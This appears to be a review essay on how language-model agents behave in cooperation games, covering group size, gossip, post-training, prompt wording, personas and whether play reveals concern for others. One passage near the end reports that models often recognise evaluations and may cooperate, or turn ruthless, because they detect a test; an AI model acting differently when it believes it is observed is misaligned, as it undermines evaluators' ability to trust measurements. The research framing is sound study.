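Group size matters in the public goods game because a contributor loses more in a larger group. When an agent contributes 1 unit, the software doubles it and divides it equally among the group. In a group of 4, the contributor gets back 0.50 and loses 0.50. In a group of 64, it gets back 0.03 and loses 0.97.

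Large groups are also less likely to consist only of cooperative agents. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, an agent's partners all have it one time in eight in a group of four, but almost never in a group of 64. Groups made up entirely of cooperators earn a lot, which encourages others to copy them. In large groups, selfish agents nearly always share in what the cooperators produce.

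Collective strategies could also fail for other reasons. In groups of 64, Gemini's agents earned only about half the possible payoff in the common-pool game, even when all of them had the collective instruction. In the threshold game, many collective agents contributed when the group already had enough contributors, which lowered their own payoff without helping anyone.

### Gossip among agents told to be selfish

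Large populations need some way for cooperators to find each other or for defectors to lose out. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested whether gossip could do this in a donation game where the same pair never meets twice. Only the donor and recipient see the donor's choice, but the recipient can publish a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

The prompt describes each agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, with a utility that is only its own expected payoff. The experiment therefore tests whether gossip can support cooperation between agents with selfish goals. It has no generations or copying, so it doesn't test whether cooperation survives selection.

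Without gossip, giving never pays, because no future donor can find out about it. With truthful gossip, donors can refuse anyone with a recorded defection. Let a gift cost the donor c and bring the recipient a benefit of b, and let γ be the discount factor. A donor that always gives, and receives a gift every second round, can expect

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

Refusing earns nothing now or later, so giving is at least as good when γ ≥ c/b. The experiment used γ = 0.99. The table shows how often donors gave when the prompt described a game with no end.

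| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

This is good evidence that cooperation can rest on self-interest alone, because most of the models gave only when others could hear about it. But the prompts made the incentive easy to see. Agents in the gossip version read that messages would be permanently visible and that future agents might act on them, while agents in the other version read that nobody else would find out. The runs were also short, and each agent made only four decisions as a donor.

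A separate condition told the agents the exact number of rounds, which Vallinder and Hughes's prompts had left out. In theory, selfish agents who know when the game ends should never give, even with gossip. The models trained to reason at length mostly followed this prediction, but some chat models still cooperated at high rates. Concern for the recipients is an unlikely explanation because these models were instructed to be selfish. They may have failed to take the endpoint into account.

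Gossip also gave agents some protection against defectors. When an agent that always defected joined the group, the others gave to it less and less often. In another test, two defectors praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the other agents still earned more than the defectors because they checked the messages against their own experience.

Replacing the messages with a 0 or 1 greatly reduced cooperation if the agents hadn't been given a shared meaning for the two signals. Even with a shared meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with written gossip.

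### What selection rewards

Selection depends on payoffs, so it favors behavior that earns more under the rules, regardless of motive. Two agents that make the same gifts earn the same payoff, even if one gives because it cares about the recipient and the other gives to protect its reputation.

Copying successful strategies can make cooperation fragile. Vallinder and Hughes describe a well-known problem in the theory of indirect reciprocity, which arises when some agents help everyone and others help only those with a good record. As long as nobody defects, both kinds earn the same, so selection doesn't stop the unconditional helpers from becoming more common by chance. If they take over, a defector can exploit them all, because none of them refuses to help.

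Selection can also produce behavior that no agent has a motive for. Pilgrim and colleagues never told their agents about the payments or gave them feedback, yet the population in the token market evolved to put little effort into its answers. Selection acted only on token use, but accuracy also collapsed because agents that wrote less made more mistakes.

Concern for others affects selection when it changes what an agent does. Agents that keep giving when nobody can find out lower their own payoffs and get nothing in return, so they should gradually disappear when strategies are copied according to payoff. They have a better chance in small groups, where they sometimes have only each other as partners and all benefit. Even then, selection preserves their concern only because it raises their payoffs, so it remains unclear whether an agent selected for cooperating would care about its partners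 for their own sake.

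## How much do training and prompt wording change the result?

Training and prompt wording shape how an agent plays before selection can act on it. In some experiments, either one affects cooperation more than the payoffs do.

### The same models before and after post-training

Developers usually train a language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good responses, and a later stage rewards responses that people prefer or that are correct.

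In the main CoopShift experiment, Liu and colleagues tested the same seven families of small open-weight models as in their final-round test, each before post-training, after supervised fine-tuning, and after preference or reward training. Copies of one version played each other for 200 rounds in each of the seven games, under 84 combinations of payoffs and group sizes. In the prompt, the researchers told the models there was a 99% chance of another round and asked them to aim for long-run points, but didn't mention that the game would stop after 200 rounds.

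The prompt showed the last two rounds in half of the games and the last forty in the other half. Averaged over the six two-option games, the longer record lowered cooperation by 1.2 percentage points in the pretrained models, 8.1 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.9 after preference or reward training. Every post-trained version cooperated less with the longer record. Most of the extra decline was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and the additional 2.8 points after preference or reward training could be due to chance.

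The averages hide large differences between families. The table shows how often each family contributed in the public goods game with the forty-round record, and by how many percentage points the longer record raised or lowered cooperation across the six games.

| Family | Contributed: pretrained | Contributed: fine-tuned | Contributed: preference or reward | Longer record: pretrained | Longer record: fine-tuned | Longer record: preference or reward |
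|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 100% | 38% | 36% | 0.0 | −16.1 | −18.1 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99% | 36% | 4% | +0.9 | −5.6 | −9.7 |
| Llama/Tülu 3 | 98% | 38% | 30% | +1.4 | −6.0 | −12.9 |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48% | 54% | 89% | +1.3 | −2.4 | −4.4 |
| InternLM2 | 37% | 39% | 46% | −7.6 | −2.3 | −2.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16% | 53% | 41% | −6.0 | −10.9 | −19.7 |
| OLMo 3 | 10% | 7% | 13% | +1.7 | −13.5 | −8.9 |

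Average contributions fell from 58% in the pretrained models to 37% in the last stage, entirely because of the three families whose pretrained versions nearly always contributed. The other four contributed more after preference or reward training than before any post-training, so the experiment doesn't show that post-training generally makes models less cooperative.

Near-constant contribution is also a poor sign of cooperativeness. The pretrained SmolLM2 chose the cooperative option more than 99% of the time in five of the games, but in the traveler's dilemma its claims averaged only about 4 on a scale from 0 to 100. A model that usually picks the same position in a list of options could produce this pattern. A model that hardly ever changes its choice also can't react to a longer record. Without those three families, the longer record lowered cooperation by about 3 points in the pretrained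 models and 9 in the last stage. Post-training still seems to strengthen the effect, but four families are a small sample, and in InternLM2 it weakened the effect.

### Why a longer record can hurt

A longer record keeps each defection visible for longer. Suppose two players always cooperate when the record shows no defections, but each cooperates only half the time when it shows any. The chance that neither defects in the next two rounds is 1 in 16, so players who see only the last two rounds soon return to constant cooperation. Players who see the last forty would need forty rounds in a row without a defection, which would practically never happen.

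An earlier study, *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave the effect its name. It tested seven open-weight models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-OSS-120B, in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a public goods game and a trust game. Games lasted up to 500 rounds, and prompts showed between 0 and 80 past rounds. Cooperation declined as prompts showed more past rounds in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other 10 regardless of how many were shown.

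Cooperation sometimes fell sharply when models saw more rounds of history. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two rounds and 20.6% when it saw eighty. In the trust game, Gemma 3 12B fell from 51.2% to 9.5%. Having no history also reduced cooperation, since a player that can't see what its partner did can't reciprocate.

The decline in cooperation depends on the content of the record as well as its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the real record with an invented cooperative one of the same length, much of the cooperation returned. Stopping the models from reasoning before they chose often made the decline smaller, so reasoning may lead models to focus on past defections.

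CoopShift also compared shown and hidden records in a version where another round was likely. In that version, showing the record lowered contributions by 16 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 22 after preference or reward training, though the effect again varied considerably between families.

Researchers rarely test how the number of past rounds shown to a model affects the result, though this number differs between the experiments in earlier sections. Tewolde and colleagues showed their models three past rounds, while Payne and Alloui-Cros showed theirs as many as twenty. This could account for part of the difference in cooperation rates between studies.

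### Do post-trained models respond more to payoffs?

In CoopShift's public goods game, each unit a player contributes gives a fixed return to every group member, including the contributor. Lowering this return from 0.8 to 0.4 triples the contributor's net loss per unit, from 0.2 to 0.6. The table shows average contribution rates with the forty-round record.

| Return to each player | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
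|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net cost to the contributor | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Pretrained | 59.8% | 58.6% | 57.1% | 57.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.2% | 38.6% | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Preference or reward training | 42.2% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 31.4% |

The post-trained models responded more than the pretrained ones, though a drop of about 10 points is modest for a tripling of the cost. The families again differed: in its last training stage, Tülu 3's contribution rate dropped from 45% to 18% as the return fell, while DeepSeekMath contributed about 4% of the time at every return.

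A selfish player had reason to contribute at all four returns. In a group of three with grim-trigger partners, contributing is worthwhile if the continuation probability is at least (1 − r) / 2r, where r is the return. That threshold is 0.125 at a return of 0.8 and 0.75 at 0.4, both well below the stated probability of 0.99. Even at the lowest return, an opening contribution raises the player's expected payoff if the chance that both partners will reciprocate is above about 3%. The models that contributed less as the return fell were therefore probably reacting to the loss in the current round, not to a change in which choice earns more over the whole game.

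Training for a different purpose can undo some of these effects. Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through four later training stages, none of which was designed to change how the model plays games. Training it to follow explicit instructions raised cooperation in five of the games from 39% to 53% with the forty-round record. It also reduced the decline in cooperation across the tested payoffs from 12.6 points to 0.8. After two further stages, which rewarded correct mathematics and working code, the decline was back to 12.6 points. These estimates vary a lot between runs.

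Testing a single decision can also misrepresent the effect of training. In a one-shot public goods game, models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often after preference or reward training than after supervised fine-tuning alone. In repeated play with the longer record, they contributed 0.8 points less often. In the volunteer's dilemma, the difference went from 2.7 points higher to 7.3 points lower, and it shifted in the same direction in all seven families.

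### Do small open models represent frontier ones?

CoopShift's models are far smaller than frontier models are thought to be. Companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their frontier models, so outside researchers can't repeat the comparison on them.

Other models may well produce different results from CoopShift's. In *The Memory Curse*, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which are larger than any CoopShift model, were among those that kept cooperating in several games however long the record of play was. Developers also use different training data and rewards, and CoopShift shows that these differences can raise or lower cooperation.

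Affonso's broader comparison covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games test cooperation, and the others test coordination, trust, fairness, bargaining, competition, risk and strategic reasoning. The models were similar in some respects, such as coordination, where their rates ranged from 62% to 85%. They differed most in cooperation, and newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. The table follows two lines of smaller models through three generations.

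| Line | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-5 Mini | 50.3% | 38.5% | 6.3% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash | 8.3% | 28.5% | 56.8% |

Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would thus make an agent much less cooperative, while upgrading from Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash would make it more cooperative. Affonso describes OpenAI's decline as a fall from 50.3% to 1.5%, but the 1.5% is for GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model than the Minis. The fall from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini is still 44 points.

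Larger models from the same companies often cooperated more. Four larger Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, compared with about 40% for the two versions of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Some of this gap may come from the opponents, because a model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do. Affonso ran nine of the larger models only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the other 16 models also played against each other. The comparisons in the table don't have this problem, because all six models had the same kinds of opponents.

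Affonso concludes that a model's developer is the best predictor of how much it cooperates. The developer is a good predictor for Anthropic's larger models but a weaker one for OpenAI's models, whose cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 53.7%, and Google's, which range from 8.3% to 56.8%.

Models from different developers also behave differently near a known endpoint. In ten-round cooperation games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, much like GPT-5 in Pal and colleagues' experiment. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round ten, and many of its defections in that round may have been responses to opponents who had just defected. Over all rounds, it cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after one had defected. If 59% of its opponents had cooperated in round nine, those rates alone would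 give about 57% cooperation in round ten. The announced end may therefore have had little effect on how it played.

A model can behave differently from one experiment to the next. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated consistently in *The Memory Curse* and in every round of Pal and colleagues' games. But in Affonso's cooperation games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after one had defected. The training was the same, so the difference must come from the games or their prompts.

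### Training models to behave morally

Developers can reward moral conduct directly in the games during training. *MoralReason* (2025) describes how Tennant and colleagues did this in 2024, with separate rewards based on utilitarian and deontological ethics.

A utilitarian reward depends on everyone's welfare. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who cooperates raises the pair's total from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates, and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects. Training on the total should therefore teach a model to cooperate whatever its partner does. A deontological reward depends on whether an action follows a rule, such as never defecting on someone who has just cooperated. That rule leaves the model free to retaliate against a defector. Both rewards would teach the same behavior towards a partner who has just cooperated, but they might teach different behavior towards one who has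 just defected.

*MoralReason* reports that the trained conduct carried over to similar games. It also notes that the training was long and that the test games closely resembled the training games, so it is hard to tell how far the effect would extend. A model that has learned how to act on a familiar kind of payoff table may not apply the same principle to a negotiation described in ordinary prose.

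A simpler method is to train the model on examples of the right choices. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to turn GPT-4o into a selfish agent or a moral one. The examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player sees the other's move before choosing, and a formula determined the best choice for each kind of agent.

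The moral agent follows a model from economics called *homo moralis*, which asks in part what would happen if everybody did the same. It maximises

(1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if the partner made the same choice,

where k is between 0 and 1. In a single round of the standard game with simultaneous moves, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 to this agent, and defecting is worth 5 − 4k. It therefore cooperates if k is at least 1/2. Unlike an agent with a weight on others' payoff, it doesn't count the partner's points at all, so two agents trained on different moral theories could play identically here.

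In the memory-curse study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on written reasoning from the public goods game only, selecting reasoning that paid attention to long-term consequences. With an eighty-round record, cooperation then rose by 14.7 to 79.3 percentage points in the four games. It reached nearly 100% in the public goods game and in two games absent from the training data, the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma.

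The transfer effect is large, but it's less clear what transferred. Liu and colleagues chose the examples for their reasoning, not their actions, yet 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. Mistral may therefore have learned to think ahead, or simply to cooperate. It can't have only memorised a label, because the options had different labels in the other games. Including an equal number of forward-looking examples that ended in justified defection would have helped separate the two explanations.

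### Telling an agent to maximise its points

Many prompts in these experiments tell agents to maximise their own points, but few experiments have varied that instruction alone. CoopShift changed it together with the statement about future rounds. Affonso planned to test different goals but didn't run those tests at scale.

The climate game in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives the clearest measurement. When no catastrophe could happen, adding a sentence about a player's own payoff to the prompt almost eliminated Claude Haiku 4.5's contributions but barely changed Grok 4.20's.

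Under the same instruction to maximise points, Claude still gave its fair share at a 90% risk, when contributing also served its own interests. Such an instruction therefore has no fixed effect on cooperation, since it can remove contributions that don't benefit the agent while leaving those that do.

### Giving an agent a personality

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large either a "selfish" or a "cooperative" persona (a description of who the agent is supposed to be). The agents played a three-player public goods game that they knew would last ten rounds.

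With the selfish persona, Claude contributed about 2% of the time, Mistral about 1% and GPT-4o never. They contributed this rarely even when they would have lost little by it. The loss depended on how much the software multiplied the contributions. With the highest multiplier, 2.9, a player who contributed 10 units got 9.67 back, a net loss of 0.33, and each of the other two players also got 9.67.

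The cooperative persona kept some agents contributing until late in the game, but others still defected. The prompt may have weakened the persona's effect, since it told every agent to maximise its personal payoff. Agents with the cooperative persona therefore had conflicting instructions.

Giving a model a life story can affect its play less than giving it a direct label. For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 characters with names, ages and backgrounds, including a trusting student, a man who always looks for profit and an unemployed man in debt. Four small open-weight models played these characters in a 15-round game against GPT-4.1 mini. In each round, both players talked and then chose to split or steal, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

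Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B chose to split throughout most games, although half of the characters were self-interested, anxious or vengeful. The two Gemma models varied more. Across all models, characters described as altruistic or dutiful cooperated most consistently, and those described as analytical were more likely to exploit their partner. But only two of the 20 characters were analytical, and the 160 games work out to one for each combination of character, model and randomness setting.

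Leon and colleagues also cite a study by Sakai and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated more when given an agreeable personality. This might also make them easier to exploit, so giving a shopping agent a friendly manner could affect the prices a company pays.

### Changing the language

Translating a prompt can change what agents do even though the incentives stay the same. In the public goods game, agents with cooperative personas cooperated more in English than in Vietnamese, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-4o had the largest gap, while Mistral Large behaved almost identically in the two languages. The samples were small, with six to ten runs per condition.

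It isn't clear that any language generally makes models more cooperative. Huynh and colleagues also used a classifier to match models' moves in the prisoner's dilemma to well-known strategies. Their main text associates Arabic and Vietnamese with constant defection, but their appendix reports the most constant defection in English and the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese. In both places they attribute the differences to cultural values in the training data, which isn't convincing because they use the same explanation for opposite results.

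A translation can also change the tone of an instruction or how clearly it explains the payoffs. To separate these effects from those of the language itself, researchers would need several independent translations and a test of whether the model understood each one. Even within one language, small wording changes affected how models played the dictator game, although removing the words "king" and "peasant" made little difference to the two models tested in SovSim.

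### Multiplying every payoff by ten

Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number shouldn't matter to a payoff-maximiser. The threshold for cooperation, (T − R) / (T − P), stays the same because its top and bottom scale equally. The weight a player must place on others' payoff to cooperate in a last round also stays the same.

Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of payoff size in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by multiplying the standard payoffs by 0.1, 1 or 10. GPT-4o defected more when payoffs were smallest, whereas Mistral Large tended to defect more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Results were mostly similar for the standard and large payoffs, and differed most clearly for the smallest. The paper shows these differences in charts but doesn't give cooperation rates, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

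Huynh and colleagues also describe the game inconsistently. They present its amounts (10, 6, 2 and 0) as payoffs, but label the option that gives both players 6 as defection and the one that gives both 2 as cooperation. Those labels make sense only if the amounts are penalties, and the results section calls them penalties. Huynh and colleagues suggest that Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it read the Vietnamese prompt with the smallest amounts, and tried to get the highest penalty instead of the lowest. In this game, an agent that tries to maximise its penalty will cooperate with a defector, and will defect on a cooperator only by accident, so its moves are weak evidence of how it responds to incentives.

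## Can behaviour in these games show terminal concern?

Psychologists face the same problem with people. Someone who helps a stranger may want the stranger to be better off, or may want praise, a clear conscience or relief from an upsetting sight. Asking people why they helped doesn't settle the question, because they often don't know their motives or won't admit them. The In-Mind article *Altruism* compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns, since the same helpful act fits either kind of motive.

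One way to test for terminal concern is to change the situation so that helping no longer serves another goal the agent might have. For example, a student who shows interest only to get a better grade should stop once the grades are in. If the interest continues, the grade wasn't the ultimate goal. Known last rounds and partners who can't retaliate test players in these games the same way, because they remove the reward for cooperating.

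### Batson's easy escape

The psychologist Daniel Batson used this method for decades. In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw call a motive altruistic if its ultimate goal is to benefit the other person rather than oneself, and they argue that empathy produces such motives.

In a 1981 experiment, Batson and colleagues had students watch a young woman who appeared to be receiving electric shocks. The students could offer to take her place. If they refused, some could leave early, while others had to keep watching. To vary empathy, Batson and colleagues described the woman's values and interests as either similar to the student's own or different. A set of reading notes, *doris and stitch moral psychology*, gives the share of students who offered to help:

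| | Low empathy | High empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy escape | 18% | 91% |
| Difficult escape | 64% | 82% |

People who help only to end their own discomfort should leave when leaving is easy. Most of the students with little empathy left, but nearly all of those with more empathy stayed and helped. This is evidence that the more empathetic students were not acting from this particular selfish motive.

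Other selfish motives remain possible. For example, a student might help in order to avoid later guilt, which leaving early would not prevent. Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) list experiments on guilt, shame, social disapproval, sadness and the pleasure of sharing someone else's relief. They grant that Batson's side had largely won this debate, though some psychologists remained unconvinced.

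One objection to calling empathetic help entirely selfless is that people feel empathy for those in whom they see part of themselves. Self-play raises a similar problem, because a model that favours its own copy may not be favouring someone else.

### Ultimate desires

The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson examined this debate in *Unto Others* (1998). In their terms, terminal concern is an ultimate rather than instrumental desire for someone else's welfare.

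Sober and Wilson argued that experiments like Batson's can refute particular selfish explanations but not selfishness in general, because a sceptic can always suggest another private benefit. They therefore turned to how altruistic motives might have evolved. A parent who cares only about its own comfort will look after a child only if the child's distress reliably makes the parent uncomfortable and helping seems the best way to feel better. A parent who also wants the child to do well for the child's own sake has a second reason to help, so natural selection should tend to favour parents with both motives.

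This argument uses evidence about where a motive came from as well as what it leads people to do. The same approach could help with language models, because developers can inspect and change how the models are trained.

### Do the choices fit a stable preference?

One can test whether a player's choices fit any stable set of values before asking why it values a partner's payoff. Andreoni and Miller, who also ran the ten-round games with a tit-for-tat program, did this in *Giving According to GARP* (2002). Their subjects divided tokens between themselves and another person several times. The number of tokens and their value to each person varied, so giving up the same amount of one's own payoff gave the other person more in some choices than in others.

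The test was whether a subject's choices contradicted each other. Suppose a subject picks division A when B is available, and later picks B when A is available and would leave tokens to spare. No stable preference explains both choices. About nine in ten subjects never contradicted themselves, and roughly a quarter were perfectly selfish.

A formula can describe a person's concern if their choices are consistent, but consistency doesn't show the reason for that concern. Someone who always equalises payoffs is consistent whether they care about the other person or are just following a rule.

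The choices may also depend on which options the experimenter offers. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) gave both players $5 and the dictator another $5. Dictators could only give in the basic version but could also take some of the partner's money in the others. In one of those other versions, both players had earned their money through half an hour of work.

| Version | Dictators | Gave something | Average transfer to partner |
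|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, money earned | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

In List's experiment, adding the option to take one dollar halved the share of dictators who gave, even though under the usual models of concern for others, a dictator who gives when they could have kept everything should still give when they could also have taken. List builds on an earlier experiment by Bardsley, which also found that the option to take reduced giving. Dictators in that experiment could give up to seven units or take up to two.

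List suggests that the options affect what people think is expected of them. In the ordinary game, an experimenter hands someone money and asks whether they want to share it, and giving nothing is the most selfish thing they can do. If they can also take money from the other person, giving nothing looks decent by comparison.

This means that the amount someone gives in one version of the game is a poor measure of how much they care. It doesn't show that people are selfish underneath. Many dictators still avoided the most selfish option, and when players had earned their money, 66% neither gave nor took.

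The equal splits that most models chose as dictators may be just as fragile, and adding an option to take would test this. SovSim's prompt comes close to List's taking versions because it gives the king "the sovereign right to extract any amount" of what the peasants leave, which could suggest that taking a lot is acceptable.

### Why a model might cooperate when it doesn't pay

Batson's rivals had to explain helping by hidden benefits to the helper. A language model's helping can also be explained without any benefit to the model.

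A model may be imitating human text. It may follow what people recommend more closely than what they do, since models in the dictator role mostly split the money equally, while people in that role keep well over half on average.

A model could imitate a caring person so consistently that it made real sacrifices in unfamiliar situations. The difference between imitating concern and having it would then matter much less for predicting the model's behaviour. But most experiments so far use famous games, where a model can copy the standard advice without considering anyone's welfare.

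Post-training could have a similar effect by rewarding agreeable answers until cooperation becomes a habit. One way to tell habit from concern is to vary how much the partner gains while holding constant what the model gives up by cooperating. A model that cares about its partner should cooperate more as the partner gains more, while a model acting from habit might not. In an extreme case from the climate game, four models gave up units even though nobody could benefit from them.

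A model may also fail to recognise that defecting would earn it more, whereas Batson's students knew they could leave. Asking the model separately which move earns more would help check for this, but a model can answer correctly and still not apply the answer during the game, as GPT-4o-mini did in SovSim.

A model that recognises a test might cooperate because it has learned that evaluators approve of cooperation. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from real use with accuracy well above chance, though not as well as people could. A prompt that gives the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 and no reason for playing is especially easy to recognise as an experiment.

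Recognising a test could equally make a model more ruthless, because it may conclude that no real person will lose anything. Test awareness so makes both kinds of behaviour harder to interpret, and repeating the game in the same artificial setting doesn't help. It would be better to place the same incentives in an ordinary-looking task, such as dividing computing time between two users' jobs.

### Partners described as similar

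A selfish player might also cooperate because it believes that a similar partner will make the same choice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a one-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The prompt described both agents as trying to maximise their own points, and gave the similarity of the partner's decision-making to the model's own as a percentage, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Nine models each answered ten times at each level.

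Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When similarity was mentioned, six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

The other three models didn't follow this pattern. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level of similarity, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when similarity was 80%, then fell back to zero as similarity rose further.

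Similarity could give a selfish player a reason to cooperate. Suppose the partner makes the same choice as the player with probability b and otherwise defects. Cooperating is then worth 2b and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better if b is above 1/2. If the partner otherwise makes the opposite choice, cooperating is still worth 2b but defecting is worth 3 − 2b, so b has to be above 3/4. Most of the models' written reasoning used the first assumption, but a few examples used the second.

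Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome, so it should treat its own cooperation as evidence that its partner will cooperate. Under causal decision theory, a player should consider only what its action causes. Its move doesn't cause its partner's choice, so defecting is better even against an exact copy. GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning tended to follow the causal view.

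A player's belief that its partner is similar is easy to mistake for concern. Cooperating in this game costs the player 1 point and gives the partner 2, so a player who ignores similarity cooperates if its weight on the partner's payoff is at least 1/2. The threshold for b is also 1/2. When Kundu and colleagues raised each player's gain from the other's cooperation by 3 points, both thresholds fell to 1/5. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma then cooperated almost fully once the stated similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. So the test suggested above, which raises the partner's gain, can rule out a simple habit but can't separate concern from an expectation that the partner will choose alike.

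Varying the stated similarity between players distinguishes concern for the partner from self-interest, unless a model cares more about partners who resemble it. The models' written reasoning suggests self-interest. Kundu and colleagues used another model to label the reasons, and it found arguments about the player's own payoff throughout. Arguments that similar players should choose alike became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of answers. Arguments about the players' total welfare were mostly absent, but the prompt had asked for selfish play.

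Some of the cooperation had little to do with careful reasoning of either kind. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. In another test, the models were told that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how a partner will play. Gemini and Claude still responded to these scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored them, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score reached 100%. The word "similar" may itself encourage cooperation. People also help strangers more readily after learning that they share a birthday.

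This explanation could apply to earlier results. Four models cooperated in the announced last round of Pal and colleagues' games. If they did so out of concern, they must have given their partner's payoff a weight of at least 2/3. But a completely selfish player would also cooperate if it thought there was at least a 50% chance that its partner would match its choice, and that the partner would otherwise cooperate whatever the player did. Pal and colleagues' prompts didn't mention similarity, so the models would have had to assume it. They might well do so, given how models responded when Kundu and colleagues showed five of them each other's benchmark answers and reasoning. The models rated themselves as highly similar to one another, even on a difficult exam where they often gave different answers.

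Stronger models may be more inclined to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models favored evidential decision theory more. Last-round cooperation between newer models could therefore rise without any increase in concern.

Letting one player move last removes the problem, because once a player has seen its partner's choice, its own choice is no longer evidence about what the partner will do. Kings in SovSim are in this position, so their restraint in the final month is a better sign of concern than cooperation in a simultaneous game.

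### Defection is ambiguous too

A model that defects may just be obeying an instruction to maximise its own points. Such an instruction can have a strong effect, as the climate game showed.

Some agents also act for someone else. When a shopping agent bargains hard, its user keeps the savings. Its behaviour may reflect loyalty to the user rather than indifference to the seller, just as a lawyer can care about people and still argue only one side of a case.

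The prompt may also give the model no reason to think that low scores hurt anyone. Capturing an opponent's queen in chess isn't cruel, because it's part of the game. In most of these experiments, the partner is just "another player", and nothing happens to that player afterwards. Telling the model that its partner's points determine how much money a named patient gets for treatment would make the stakes clearer, but it would also hint at the expected answer, so the result might measure the model's response to a moral cue.

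Behavior can be more or less selfish outside the laboratory than in a game. List points out that students readily give money to strangers in dictator games, while anonymous gifts of cash are rare in everyday life. Games may make unselfish behavior unusually easy to produce. Selfish behavior in a game may also disappear when the harm is real.

### GPT-4o-mini as partner and as king

GPT-4o-mini cooperated 95.7% of the time in the tournament where each game had a 75% chance of ending after every round. As king in SovSim, it took 96.1% of what the peasants had left. The two experiments differed in more than power, so these results alone don't show that the model is kind to equals and ruthless towards the weak.

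| | Tournament | King in SovSim |
|---|---|---|
| Goal in the prompt | Maximise total score | None, only a formula for this month's payoff |
| Partners | Mostly simple programs | Three copies of itself |
| Order of moves | Simultaneous | King moves last |
| Choices | Cooperate or defect | Any multiple of $3, up to everything left |
| Future | 25% chance of another round | Eleven more months |
| Best selfish choice at the start | Defect | Leave about $60 in the pool |

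In both games, GPT-4o-mini made roughly the opposite of the best selfish choice. It cooperated when the future barely mattered and ruined the pool when the future mattered a lot. The instructions don't explain this either, because it cooperated when prompted to play selfishly.

No fixed weight on others' payoff fits both results. If the model thought only about the current round, cooperating in the tournament required a weight of at least 1/4, even if it expected its partner to defect. Taking nearly everything as king required a weight of no more than 1/9. If the model did think ahead, its choice as king is even harder to explain.

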